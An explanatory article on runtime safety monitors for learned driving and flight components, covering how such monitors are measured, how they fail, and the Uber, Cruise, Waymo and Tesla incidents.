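The driver was an end-to-end network that learned by trial and error in the CARLA simulator. Terrosi and colleagues saved it at five stages of a single training run. The monitor was a conventional program with its own simulated lidar. It tracked objects across successive scans, estimated their relative speed and triggered emergency braking when needed to avoid hitting something ahead.

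Each version of the driver made the same 2,400 trips, split evenly between four levels of traffic. The researchers first ran every trip without the monitor until the car crashed or reached its destination. For each crash, they then replayed the driver's recorded actions and let the monitor brake only in the last two seconds before impact. Had the monitor been on for the whole trip, a false alarm might have slowed the car early, and it would never have met the hazard. Coverage is the share of crashes that the monitor prevented.

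The table shows the results with twice the default number of other vehicles.

| Version of the driver | Crashes per 100 km without the monitor | Coverage | Crashes per 100 km with the monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96 | 71% | 28 |
| 2 | 69 | 75% | 17 |
| 3 | 76 | 71% | 22 |
| 4 | 79 | 73% | 21 |
| 5 | 51 | 60% | 20 |

Version 5 crashed 26% less often than version 2 without the monitor, but 18% more often with it. Averaged over all four levels of traffic, the driver's own crash rate fell by 31% between these versions, while the whole car's rose by 13%.

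This happened because the extra training reduced only the crashes that the monitor could prevent. Over 100 km, the monitor prevented about 52 of version 2's 69 crashes, but only 31 of version 5's 51. On balance, training removed 21 crashes that the monitor would have prevented and added three that it couldn't. For example, a driver might learn to brake for stationary cars straight ahead, which a lidar monitor handles easily, but also start to take corners faster and meet cars that the monitor detects too late. This example is hypothetical because Terrosi and colleagues didn't report which kinds of crash became rarer.

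The 18% rise may be partly due to chance. Each version made 600 trips at each level of traffic, and by a rough calculation, chance alone could easily produce a 10% gap between two such crash rates. Coverage in default traffic fell from 76% with version 2 to 57% with version 5, a drop far too large to be due to chance.

Terrosi and colleagues say their experiment proves that the effect can occur but doesn't show how common it is in real cars. Their car was very immature. Even version 5 crashed about once every 3.4 km in default traffic without the monitor.

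### Reusing an old coverage figure

Suppose a team measures the monitor's coverage with version 2 of the driver, then retrains the driver and uses the old figure in its safety case for version 5. The team would predict 10.7 crashes per 100 km, averaged over the four levels of traffic. The simulated car had 17.4, so the prediction is 39% too low, even though the monitor's code has not changed.

Even if a team drops the coverage figure, it cannot assume that a safer driver with the same monitor will make the car at least as safe as before. Version 5 is a counterexample. Terrosi and colleagues conclude that engineers have to assess the driver and monitor together after every change to the learned part. This is expensive for companies that regularly retrain their networks on fleet data.

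Measuring coverage also becomes harder as the driver improves, because it requires dangerous failures. A driver that crashes once in a million kilometres would need 600 million simulated kilometres to produce 600 crashes, the number one version had at one level of traffic. Engineers could stage hazards instead, but the measured coverage would then depend on the mix of hazards they chose.

One possible remedy is to measure coverage separately for each kind of hazard, as the ISCaP template does by assigning each dangerous pattern its own crash rate. After retraining, the team could keep those figures and estimate only how often the new driver causes each hazard. This works only if the categories are narrow enough. If "car ahead" includes both slow approaches and sudden cut-ins, training can change the mix within the category, and therefore the coverage.

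### What a monitor removes and what it costs

A monitor that never let the car move would have perfect coverage, so coverage alone can't show whether a monitor is any good. Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, propose three measures, each an average over a set of tests:

- safety gain = safety with the monitor − safety without it
- residual hazard = safety with a perfect component − safety with the monitor
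- availability cost = progress without the monitor − progress with it

The safety gain and the residual hazard add up to the hazard that the component poses on its own. If a component causes accidents in 15% of runs and the monitor prevents half of them, both are 7.5%.

Engineers still have to decide what counts as safety and progress, and Guerin and colleagues show how much this choice matters. In one experiment, a simulated car had a pedestrian detector that triggered emergency braking. A pedestrian stepped out from between parked cars while the researchers added smoke, sun glare or camera faults to the images. A monitor stopped the car when the image had too little contrast or a detected object appeared too suddenly. The researchers scored the same 53 runs in two ways.

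| What they counted | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection errors, frame by frame | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| Accidents and time spent driving | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |

When evaluated frame by frame, the monitor caught about three quarters of the errors and rarely interfered, but over whole runs it prevented only half the accidents and eliminated 80% of the driving time.

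False alarms had such a large effect because the car stayed stopped until the end of the run, so a single one ended the drive. If a monitor gave a false alarm in 1% of frames at random, only about 11% of 220-frame runs would finish without one. A real car could drive on after a few seconds, which would reduce this effect. But the simulated car also stopped instantly, so a real one would probably avoid fewer accidents.

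### Unusual inputs and wrong outputs

Many monitors are out-of-distribution detectors, also called novelty detectors, which flag inputs unlike the training data. Researchers often test them by mixing altered images with ordinary ones and counting how many altered ones they flag. Guerin and colleagues point out that this treats the component as right on every ordinary image and wrong on every altered one. The score therefore doesn't depend on which component the monitor protects.

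A stop-sign detector can violate both assumptions if it recognizes a sign in unusual evening light but misses a half-hidden one in an ordinary image. An out-of-distribution detector could stop the car in the first case and let it drive on in the second.

Guerin and colleagues tried two such monitors on a network that classifies small photographs. The network got 79% of the standard test images right, and the researchers then changed the brightness of those images to create unusual ones. Both monitors learned what the training images looked like, one from the classifier's own internal values and the other from a separate network. Their published scores imply these rates:

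| Monitor based on | Wrong answers that it rejected | Right answers that it rejected |
|---|---|---|
| The classifier's internal values | 23% | 23% |
| A separate network | 57% | 45% |

The first monitor was no better at finding errors than rejecting images at random. The second found more than half of the errors but rejected almost half of the correct answers. It was much better than the first at recognizing changed brightness, so a test that counted only altered images would have made it look far more useful than it was. The researchers chose simple monitors to show the effect of the scoring method, so more advanced designs may well do better.

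Combining monitors helps but reduces availability. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) applies the three measures to a network that helps an aircraft land by camera. The network made errors on about 20% of the images. One monitor checked the operating conditions, another looked for unusual images, and a third looked for inputs that the network was likely to get wrong. Together they rejected about half the errors, with an availability cost of about 0.3.

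If the false rejection rate is a share of all images, 100 images would include 20 with errors, and the monitors would catch ten of those while discarding 30 good images. They would reject 50% of the bad images and 38% of the good ones. This may be acceptable if a usable image follows soon after a rejected one, but not if the monitors reject every image during a foggy approach.

### Monitors trained on degraded images

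Engineers can also train a monitor to recognize the conditions in which a particular component does badly. Vardal, Hawkins and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components*, did this for a network that reads speed-limit signs. They cite a later study by Guerin's group, which found that a good out-of-distribution detector doesn't necessarily make a good safety monitor. Their method has four main steps:

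1. Take a set of clear images, here 4,110 pictures of German speed signs, and add blur and haze at five strengths each. This gives 25 versions of the set.
2. Measure the sign reader's accuracy on each version.
3. Label each version by what the car should do. Above 70% accuracy it drives normally, between 40% and 70% it limits its speed, and below 40% it stops or hands over to a person.
4. Train a second network to assign the right label to a single image.

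The sign reader stayed above 70% on 15 versions, but fell to between 40% and 70% on seven and below 40% on three. The second network then chose the correct label for 92% of test images. Always choosing "drive normally" would have been correct for 60% of them.

This monitor depends on the component it protects, because its labels come from the sign reader's accuracy. If the team retrained the sign reader, they could measure its accuracies again and relabel the images. That would be a practical response to the problem Terrosi and colleagues found, although the team would still have to test the new sign reader and monitor together.

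But each label describes a condition, so on a set where the sign reader is 75% accurate, the correct label for every image is "drive normally", including the quarter that it misreads. The 92% may also be optimistic, because the researchers shuffled all the degraded images before splitting them into training and test data. The monitor had therefore probably been trained on most of the test signs at another strength of blur or haze. They tested it only on images, without a vehicle that had to slow down or stop.

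### A guard against braking for ghosts

Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022), in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, built a whole system with a guard and published its safety case. SMIRK is an emergency braking system for pedestrians that runs in a simulator. It works in five steps:

1. The radar finds an object that the car would hit within four seconds.
2. A learned detector looks for a pedestrian in the latest camera image.
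3. If it finds one, an out-of-distribution detector checks whether the image resembles the training data.
4. A set of rules checks whether the report makes sense. One rule is that pedestrians don't fly.
5. If the combined confidence is high enough, the car brakes as hard as it can.

The guard consists of steps 3 and 4. It runs only after the detector has reported a pedestrian, so it can prevent braking but never trigger it. *Exploring the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI* (2021), which describes an earlier design, presents the guard as protection against missed pedestrians. In the 2022 design it can only protect against ghost braking, braking for something that isn't a pedestrian.

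The guard can make the system miss more pedestrians. If the detector misses a pedestrian in 7% of images, the most that SMIRK's requirements allow within 50 metres, and the guard wrongly rejects 3% of the correct detections, the system misses the pedestrian in 9.8% of images.

Borg and colleagues accept this tradeoff because SMIRK assists a human driver, who can still brake if the system misses a pedestrian but has almost no chance to counteract sudden full braking. In a driverless car, nobody could brake for a pedestrian the system missed, so the same guard might do more harm than good.

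The safety case follows the stages of AMLAS and contains 34 pieces of evidence, even though the team deliberately made the ODD tiny:

- a single-lane rural road with clear markings, at up to 70 km/h
- clear daytime weather with the sun overhead
- no other traffic, and no objects except at most one pedestrian
- a pedestrian who stands still or moves in a straight line at less than 15 km/h

The detector also doesn't have to recognize people who are sitting or lying on the road. Among other requirements, it must be 93% accurate within 80 metres, and it must miss a pedestrian at most once in 99% of sequences of five consecutive images.

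In the 2021 description, the danger of ghost braking is a rear-end collision, but SMIRK's ODD contains no car that could hit it from behind. Tests of the guard within that ODD can therefore count ghost braking events but not the crashes they would cause.

The team also used simple objects to stand in for ghosts. These were spheres, cubes, cones, pyramids and cylinders, with the cube and the pyramid kept for the final verification. A guard that rejects these shapes may still accept a scarecrow. Borg and colleagues list among their main lessons that simulated training data particularly limit the value of the examples without pedestrians. They also stress that nobody should install SMIRK in a real vehicle.

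### Tests in the air

The German Aerospace Center has tested a simpler kind of monitor in flight. In *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components* (2025), Torens, Jünger and colleagues used a six-rotor drone in place of an air taxi. An onboard network searched the landing site for people, represented by mannequins. The monitor checked whether the drone was inside the network's ODD, which covered heights of 20 to 50 metres, speeds up to 10 metres per second and a camera within 10 degrees of vertical. These values came from the drone's navigation sensors and a terrain map, so a bad camera image couldn't affect them.

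The team flew 12 flights and labelled 587 of the images by hand.

| | All images | Images within the ODD |
|---|---|---|
| Share of detections that were real people | 74% | 96% |
| Share of people that the network found | 51% | 87% |

The size of the improvement depends on the flight plan. Half of the flights were planned to break the limits, for example by flying at 80 metres or tilting the camera by 45 degrees. An air taxi that normally stays within its limits would gain much less from the monitor. Its network would find about 87% of people with or without the monitor, which would raise no alarm about the other 13%.

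On the last flight, the researchers stuck three layers of transparent tape over the lens to imitate a faulty camera. Brightness, saturation and contrast hardly differed from those on other flights. The fourth measure of image quality, the share of the image that consists of edges, was at most 0.01 with the tape and at least 0.1 without it. A simple threshold on that share would therefore detect this fault, but another fault might not affect any of the four measures.

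In the flights by Torens and colleagues, the monitor showed its warnings on an operator's screen and wasn't connected to the autopilot. The planned fallback is a human pilot who looks at the image and decides whether to abort the landing. The flights therefore show when the network's output is less trustworthy, but not how often a warning would prevent a landing on a person.

According to Torens and colleagues, Cofer and colleagues (2020) enclosed the learned taxiing system TaxiNet in a runtime assurance architecture like the one on He and Schumann's drone, with a monitor that could intervene. The monitor checked for large deviations from the centre line using conventional computer vision, along with position and inertial sensors, which still work when the markings are worn or hidden. Torens and colleagues note that the 2020 paper gives few details on how the system checks the video. *Searching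 for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (2023) cites a 2022 flight test in which Cofer's group ran a collision-avoidance network with runtime assurance.

A monitor of this kind needs time to act before an accident. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024) describes the same sort of taxiing task with two objectives. The functional objective is to keep the aircraft's heading and its distance from the centre line within set bounds, and the safety objective is not to run off the side of the runway. An aircraft can fail the functional objective while it is still on the runway, which gives the monitor time to stop the aircraft.

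### When the safeguard causes the harm

Terrosi and colleagues' simulation left out crashes that the monitor causes, because the monitor could brake only when a crash was about to happen. They point out that rear-end collisions after hard braking have been frequent in road tests of some automated vehicles. Their monitor did raise false alarms, in 0.4% to 1% of the safe moments they counted. If a moment is one step of the simulation, which runs at ten steps a second, a rate of 0.6% is about one false alarm every 17 seconds.

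False alarms matter more as the driver improves. Suppose they cause one unnecessary emergency stop per kilometre (an invented figure). With version 5 in default traffic, the monitor prevents about 17 crashes per 100 km, so it prevents more crashes than it causes if fewer than one stop in six leads to a crash. If the same monitor, still with 57% coverage, were used with a driver that crashes once in a million kilometres, it would prevent about 0.6 crashes over that distance but still make a million unnecessary stops. It would then cause more crashes than it prevents if more than about one stop in 1.8 million led to a crash.

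Training could also cause more false alarms. Terrosi and colleagues suggest that a driver might learn bold manoeuvres that it would complete safely, but that look dangerous enough for the monitor to brake partway through.

A false alarm can be harmful even when there is no traffic behind the vehicle. Guerin and colleagues tested a monitor for a drone that has lost its position signal and must land in a city. A network proposes landing zones free of roads and buildings, and the monitor checks each zone again at a higher resolution. If it rejects them all, the drone stops its motors and opens a parachute wherever it is. The monitor removed about 80% of the hazard when judged by the unsafe zones it rejected, but only about a third when judged by where the drone would actually land, because rejecting a good zone can leave the drone with a worse one or with the parachute.

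An air taxi has more choices after a false alarm, since it can hover and check again, ask a pilot or fly to another landing site. Torens and colleagues warn that these options can run out, for example if false detections happen in several places at once, and that an attacker could cause false detections deliberately.

Vardal and colleagues expect that too many false alarms would also lead users to ignore the monitor or turn it off. They suggest that a monitor could react only after several high-risk images in a row. This would filter out isolated false alarms but delay the reaction. A car at 50 km/h that brakes hard, at 7 metres per second squared, needs about 14 metres to stop. In Terrosi and colleagues' test, the monitor could first brake two seconds before the crash, about 28 metres away at that speed, which leaves one second to spare. Waiting for five images at ten a second would use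 half of that second.

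## Accidents and service failures in deployed vehicles

A monitor that waits for several images before it reacts gives up braking distance. The Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018 had a built-in one-second delay of this kind. Federal investigators published a detailed account of that crash, but less public information is available on three later cases: a Cruise robotaxi that dragged a pedestrian in 2023, Waymo robotaxis that blocked streets during a power cut in 2025, and Tesla cars that crashed in glare, fog or dust. In each case, a safeguard failed or itself caused harm. AMLAS and UL 4600 didn't exist in 2018, so the questions a reviewer would have asked Uber under either method are hypothetical. For the later cases, the questions are inferred from the methods' texts.

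### A pedestrian the car tracked for 5.6 seconds

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own automated driving system hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash from the car's data. The radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, and the system tracked her from then on, but it did not predict that she would be in the car's path until 1.2 seconds before impact.

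The system used an object's class (vehicle, bicycle, pedestrian or unknown) and past positions to predict its path. Whenever the class changed, the software discarded the past positions. It treated unknown objects as stationary and often assumed that vehicles and bicycles would follow their lane. It could predict that someone would cross between junctions only if it kept classifying them as a pedestrian. It never classified this woman as a pedestrian, because she was crossing away from a crosswalk, which Uber's design didn't account for.

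| Seconds before impact | Classified as | Predicted path | Braking needed to stop in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | 1.8 m/s² |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still | 2 m/s² |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | 2.7 m/s² |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still | 4 m/s² |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane | 7 m/s² |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path | 8 m/s² |

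The last column, a rough calculation from the recorded speeds, shows that gentle braking would have been enough during about the first two seconds. Between 3.8 and 2.7 seconds before the impact, the system switched her class several times between vehicle and unknown object, and each switch erased the evidence that she was moving.

Uber's software could brake at up to 7 m/s². If avoiding a collision required harder braking, it entered a phase Uber called action suppression. It held off braking for one second, or until the operator in the driver's seat took over, while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. Uber added the delay because it worried that false alarms would cause extreme manoeuvres. The software didn't alert the operator when this delay began. If braking within the limits still couldn't prevent the collision after the delay, the software sounded an alert and slowed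 the car gradually, rather than braking hard to make the impact less severe.

The delay probably mattered less than the four seconds before it. Uber also limited how quickly braking could build up, so the car needed 1.4 seconds to reach full braking. By a rough calculation, if the car had started braking 1.2 seconds before impact, it would still have hit the woman at 50 km/h or more, instead of 63 km/h.

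### Two more safeguards that didn't work

The Volvo's factory-installed emergency braking system could detect pedestrians, but it switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo and Uber considered the two systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no rule for handling commands from both. Using Volvo's system as a redundant channel would therefore have required engineering work on the brakes and radars, as well as a decision to leave it on.

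Volvo later simulated the crash with its system switched on and 20 variations of the woman's movement. The car avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 16 km/h in the other three. Volvo was testing its own product and assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. The car was also travelling at about 70 km/h, and Volvo had designed the pedestrian function for speeds up to 69 km/h. The simulation is still strong evidence that a second channel, with its own rules for when to brake, would have helped.

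The main safeguard was the operator, who was streaming a television show on her phone. While the car was moving, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console. If emergencies came without warning and were no more likely while she was watching, she could have responded to at most about 66% of them, even with perfect reactions. Uber had earlier cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. The NTSB found that the company rarely checked its recordings from a camera facing the driver's seat.

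A metric that ignores class would have scored the perception software as successful, because it kept detecting an object. A per-class metric would have counted a missed pedestrian, although one unusual pedestrian hardly changes an average. Neither metric counts how often an object's class changes, which is what affected the path prediction. An ISCaP-style pattern of dangerous errors could include these changes, but only if the people who defined it knew that the tracker discarded an object's history when its class changed.

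Under AMLAS, engineers would have described the operating environment and checked that the data covered it. This should have led them to consider people crossing between junctions, because Uber tested on urban roads at night. The tracker's rule, the one-second delay and the disabled Volvo brakes lie outside the learned component, so the engineers would have had to address them in the vehicle's safety case.

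A vehicle-level case in the style of UL 4600 would have had to address what happens when a collision is imminent and the software won't brake. Uber relied on the operator to brake, but UL 4600 doesn't cover how well people supervise a car. The NTSB dealt with this gap separately, recommending that federal regulators require companies to submit safety self-assessments before testing on public roads, and that regulators check the plans for adequate monitoring of operators. The car's fault reports wouldn't have helped, because the system reported no sensor or system failure during the trip.

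### A pull-over that dragged a pedestrian

On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human-driven car hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless car from Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. According to Smart Cities Dive, the robotaxi hit her at 30 km/h and then moved to a side lane at up to 12 km/h, dragging her about 6 metres. She survived with serious injuries.

Cruise hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the technical causes. According to IoT M2M Council's *Accident report slams Cruise leadership*, Exponent found that the robotaxi had accurately detected, classified and tracked the woman before the human driver hit her. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* reports that Exponent concluded the robotaxi couldn't have predicted the accident. The robotaxi slowed slightly a fraction of a second before it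 hit her.

The serious mistakes came after the impact. The car failed to locate the woman, misidentified which part of it had hit her and miscalculated its own position, so it drove on when it should have made an emergency stop.

Pulling over is a sensible fallback after a minor knock, because other traffic may hit a car that stays in its lane, but it is dangerous if somebody is under the car. Suppose, with an invented figure, that one in 500 cars that stay put is hit from behind and somebody is seriously injured. If dragging a trapped person always causes serious injury, pulling over is safer only when the chance that nobody is trapped is above 99.8%. The car would have to establish this just after an impact that may have left a person where its sensors have poor coverage.

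This fallback relied on the perception system in a situation that ordinary perception tests rarely include. A simpler rule might have avoided the problem. The car's sensors had registered the other vehicle hitting a pedestrian, so the software could have kept the car stopped after any impact that soon followed, without having to locate her.

The car's perception would have earned a good standard detection score because it had tracked the woman correctly in normal traffic. An AMLAS claim could have covered people lying against or under the car if the vehicle's engineers had listed that hazard and given the perception component a requirement for it. A UL 4600 safety case would have had to show that the pull-over was acceptably safe. A reviewer could usefully have asked what information the car needs before it moves again after a collision.

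Cruise acknowledges that California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended its driverless permits on 24 October. One of the stated reasons was that Cruise hadn't disclosed, at a meeting the morning after the accident, that the car had pulled forward and dragged the woman. An account that ended at the first impact would have described a crash that a human driver caused and left out the fallback's failure.

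### A fallback that 829 cars shared

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo designed its robotaxis to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but a car sometimes sends Waymo's remote staff a request to confirm that it's safe to proceed, then waits for the answer. Waymo explained in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that it had introduced these checks as a precaution early in its deployment.

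The perception and driving software apparently worked. Waymo counted more than 7,000 dark signals that its cars crossed successfully that day. The checks failed because there were too many at once. Waymo (2026) gave California's Public Utilities Commission a timeline:

- At noon, the first signals went dark, and for several hours the cars had no notable problems.
- At about 3 pm, Waymo began to call some cars back because its own facilities had lost power.
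- At about 5 pm, requests for confirmation rose far above their usual number, and some cars stood at dark junctions waiting for an answer.
- At about 5:55 pm, Waymo suspended its ride service and sped up the work of parking or recalling its cars.

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer. Over 96% of these ended when the car drove on by itself, and staff retrieved the car by hand in the rest. Waymo's figure also includes cars stuck in traffic, so not all the stops were at dark signals.

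A shared fallback can quickly run out of capacity. In a hypothetical fleet, ten remote assistants can each answer one request a minute, or 600 an hour in total. At 500 requests an hour, most cars get an answer quickly. At 700, the backlog grows by 100 requests every hour, and after an hour a car that sends a request waits about ten minutes. The 40% rise in requests has turned a short pause into a blocked junction, which also slows other traffic and may lead to more requests.

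The power cut was a common cause that made hundreds of Waymo's cars need help at the same time. A test of one car at one dark junction would miss this, because it would measure how long an assistant takes to answer when hardly anybody else is waiting. An engineer who applied that figure to the whole fleet would be assuming that the cars need help at different times. The power cut also affected Waymo's depots, which the cars needed when they left the streets.

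Waymo told a city hearing in March 2026 that it has about 70 remote assistants, in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines, according to The Voice of San Francisco. The number on duty that evening isn't public. The staff who answer the emergency services' hotline also fell behind. City dispatchers called it 31 times, and one spent 53 minutes on hold. According to the city's transportation authority, SFCTA, Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the power cut.

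Philip Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the incident looked like a failure of operational management, apparently not of the software in the cars. A stop-sign or traffic-light score would not have helped predict it, and an AMLAS claim about the detector could have remained true during the incident. UL 4600 is a better fit because the item it assesses includes the support staff on whom safety depends. A reviewer could ask how long a car may have to wait for help and how many cars may need it at once, but a good answer would still depend on someone thinking of a city-wide power cut.

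The reviewer would also have to ask whether a waiting car has reached its fallback state at all. *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, by the law scholar Bryant Walker Smith, argues that the definition of a minimal risk condition needs a lower limit. Smith would count Waymo's cars as fully able to handle their own fallback if they keep moving safely or reach such a condition while they wait for help. A car stopped in the middle of a junction doesn't seem to do either.

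San Francisco's transport agency, SFMTA, wants emergency planning requirements to grow with the size of a company's fleet, because the systemic risk grows too. This follows from the arithmetic above. If the fleet doubles and each car sends as many requests as before, the staff need twice the capacity, even though no individual car has become less safe.

Waymo now gets an internal alert when requests about dark signals suddenly rise, and its staff can mark a region as being without power. Cars in a marked region don't have to ask for confirmation, a Waymo director said in ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026). This removes the bottleneck, but it also removes a human check when junctions are most chaotic. If Waymo's safety case relied at all on that check, the company would need new evidence that the cars can cross dark junctions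 safely without it.

### A monitor that missed glare and fog

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers and brakes, but the driver has to watch the road and take over when necessary. It relies on cameras alone. In mid-2021, when Tesla began to drop radar, which could act as a second channel, it introduced a runtime monitor called the "degradation detection system". The monitor is meant to detect when glare, fog or dust impairs the cameras and warn the driver.

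The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, opened an investigation in October 2024 after four crashes in poor visibility. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) describes the suspected defect broadly, as engineering controls that fail to react appropriately. By the time NHTSA closed this stage of the investigation in March 2026, it had narrowed the suspected defect to the monitor's failure to detect poor visibility and warn the driver.

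NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) covers nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the monitor for FSD's perception software missed common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no warning until immediately before the crash. NHTSA found additional crashes in Tesla's responses, and in each of these FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. The perception software and its monitor therefore failed together, which is likely when both depend on the same cameras.

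At 100 km/h, a driver who needs two seconds to react covers 56 metres before braking, and braking to a stop at 7 m/s² takes another 55 metres. The warning therefore has to come about 110 metres, or four seconds, before the vehicle reaches a stopped car. If fog limits the cameras to 60 metres, a warning triggered by the stopped car comes too late, so the fog itself has to trigger the warning.

Tesla began to develop an update to the monitor on 28 June 2024, a day after it reported a fatal crash that had happened in November 2023. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes. In March 2026, NHTSA still didn't know when Tesla had installed the update or in which cars.

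NHTSA's investigation of Tesla's FSD in poor visibility is now an engineering analysis, the stage after which the agency can ask a company for a recall. It focuses on whether FSD can detect these conditions and alert the driver with enough time to respond (NHTSA, 2026). CarComplaints.com's *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare* reports that the investigation covers more than 3.2 million cars, up from about 2.4 million in the first stage. Electrek reports that NHTSA is examining six more incidents that may be related. NHTSA is also investigating 58 incidents in which cars using FSD broke traffic rules, for example by running red lights.

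On 2 July 2026, the regulator sent Tesla a long list of questions. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) breaks the warning into steps and asks how long each one takes:

1. Something that obscures the view appears, and the monitor recognizes it.
2. The system decides whether to keep driving.
3. It alerts the driver.
4. It hands over control.

NHTSA also wants to know which conditions the monitor can't recognize, how far the cameras can detect and classify objects in fog, smoke and glare, and what led to an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us". An AMLAS reviewer would ask similar questions about a monitor at the deployment stage.

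AMLAS lets engineers count the driver as a safeguard if they account for people's tendency to trust the machine too much. NHTSA raises the same concern, and suspects that the drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that the conditions were beyond FSD's abilities or that they had to intervene. UL 4600 is a poor fit for FSD and other driver-assistance systems. A detection score would have revealed the cameras' weakness only if the test data included enough glare, fog and dust, and it wouldn't have measured the warning time.

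### Why the cases give no rates

Investigators learn about these cases because something went wrong, so the cases show how a safeguard can fail but are poor evidence of how often it does. When Tesla's monitor warns a driver in time and the driver brakes, nobody files a crash report. A monitor with nine failures would have 99.9% coverage if it also gave 10,000 timely warnings, but only 50% if it gave nine. Tesla's estimate that the update might have affected three of nine crashes isn't a coverage figure for the new monitor, because the sample contains only crashes that the old monitor failed to prevent.

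The Uber report comes closest to allowing an estimate of the death rate. Uber's cars had made about 50,000 trips on the 18-kilometre route where the woman died, or about 900,000 kilometres if they completed it each time. One death in that distance is consistent, at 95% confidence, with a true rate anywhere from one in about 160,000 kilometres to one in about 36 million. The range is also biased, since the route is considered here only because somebody died on it.

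The companies involved also control much of the evidence. Cruise commissioned the report on its own accident. Koopman (2024), which uses the report to analyze the crash, describes 109 pages by a law firm, largely about who knew what and who told whom, and a partly redacted 86-page technical analysis. Press accounts are an imperfect substitute. Dan Luu skimmed the report and read five news stories about it, and thought four of the stories were probably written by people who hadn't read it.

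Waymo at first refused to publish the number of stalled cars, as Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported, and still reserves the right to keep such data confidential. At the March hearing, it declined to give the ratio of remote staff to cars or to say how long disabled cars had blocked traffic. The city's records can't give a comprehensive view of the effect on emergency services, according to SFMTA. Secondary accounts can also distort public numbers. The city's transportation authority wrote that over 1,500 robotaxis had stalled, apparently because it counted stops as cars.

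Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its internal data and labelling kept it from identifying all relevant crashes uniformly, so the regulator believes the count of nine may be too low. In *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, Hill and Parkinson (2026) found three more deadly US crashes in federal records, but redactions limit what the public can learn about them. The fact that a system was engaged during a crash doesn't show that the system caused it or that poor visibility contributed.

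In its July letter, NHTSA asked for some of the missing data. Tesla has to report how far its cars have driven each month since July 2024, separately for FSD, its other assistance modes and manual driving. NHTSA could then calculate crashes per kilometre for each mode. A rate for fog or glare would also require the distance driven in those conditions, which Tesla could provide only if its cars had recognized them.
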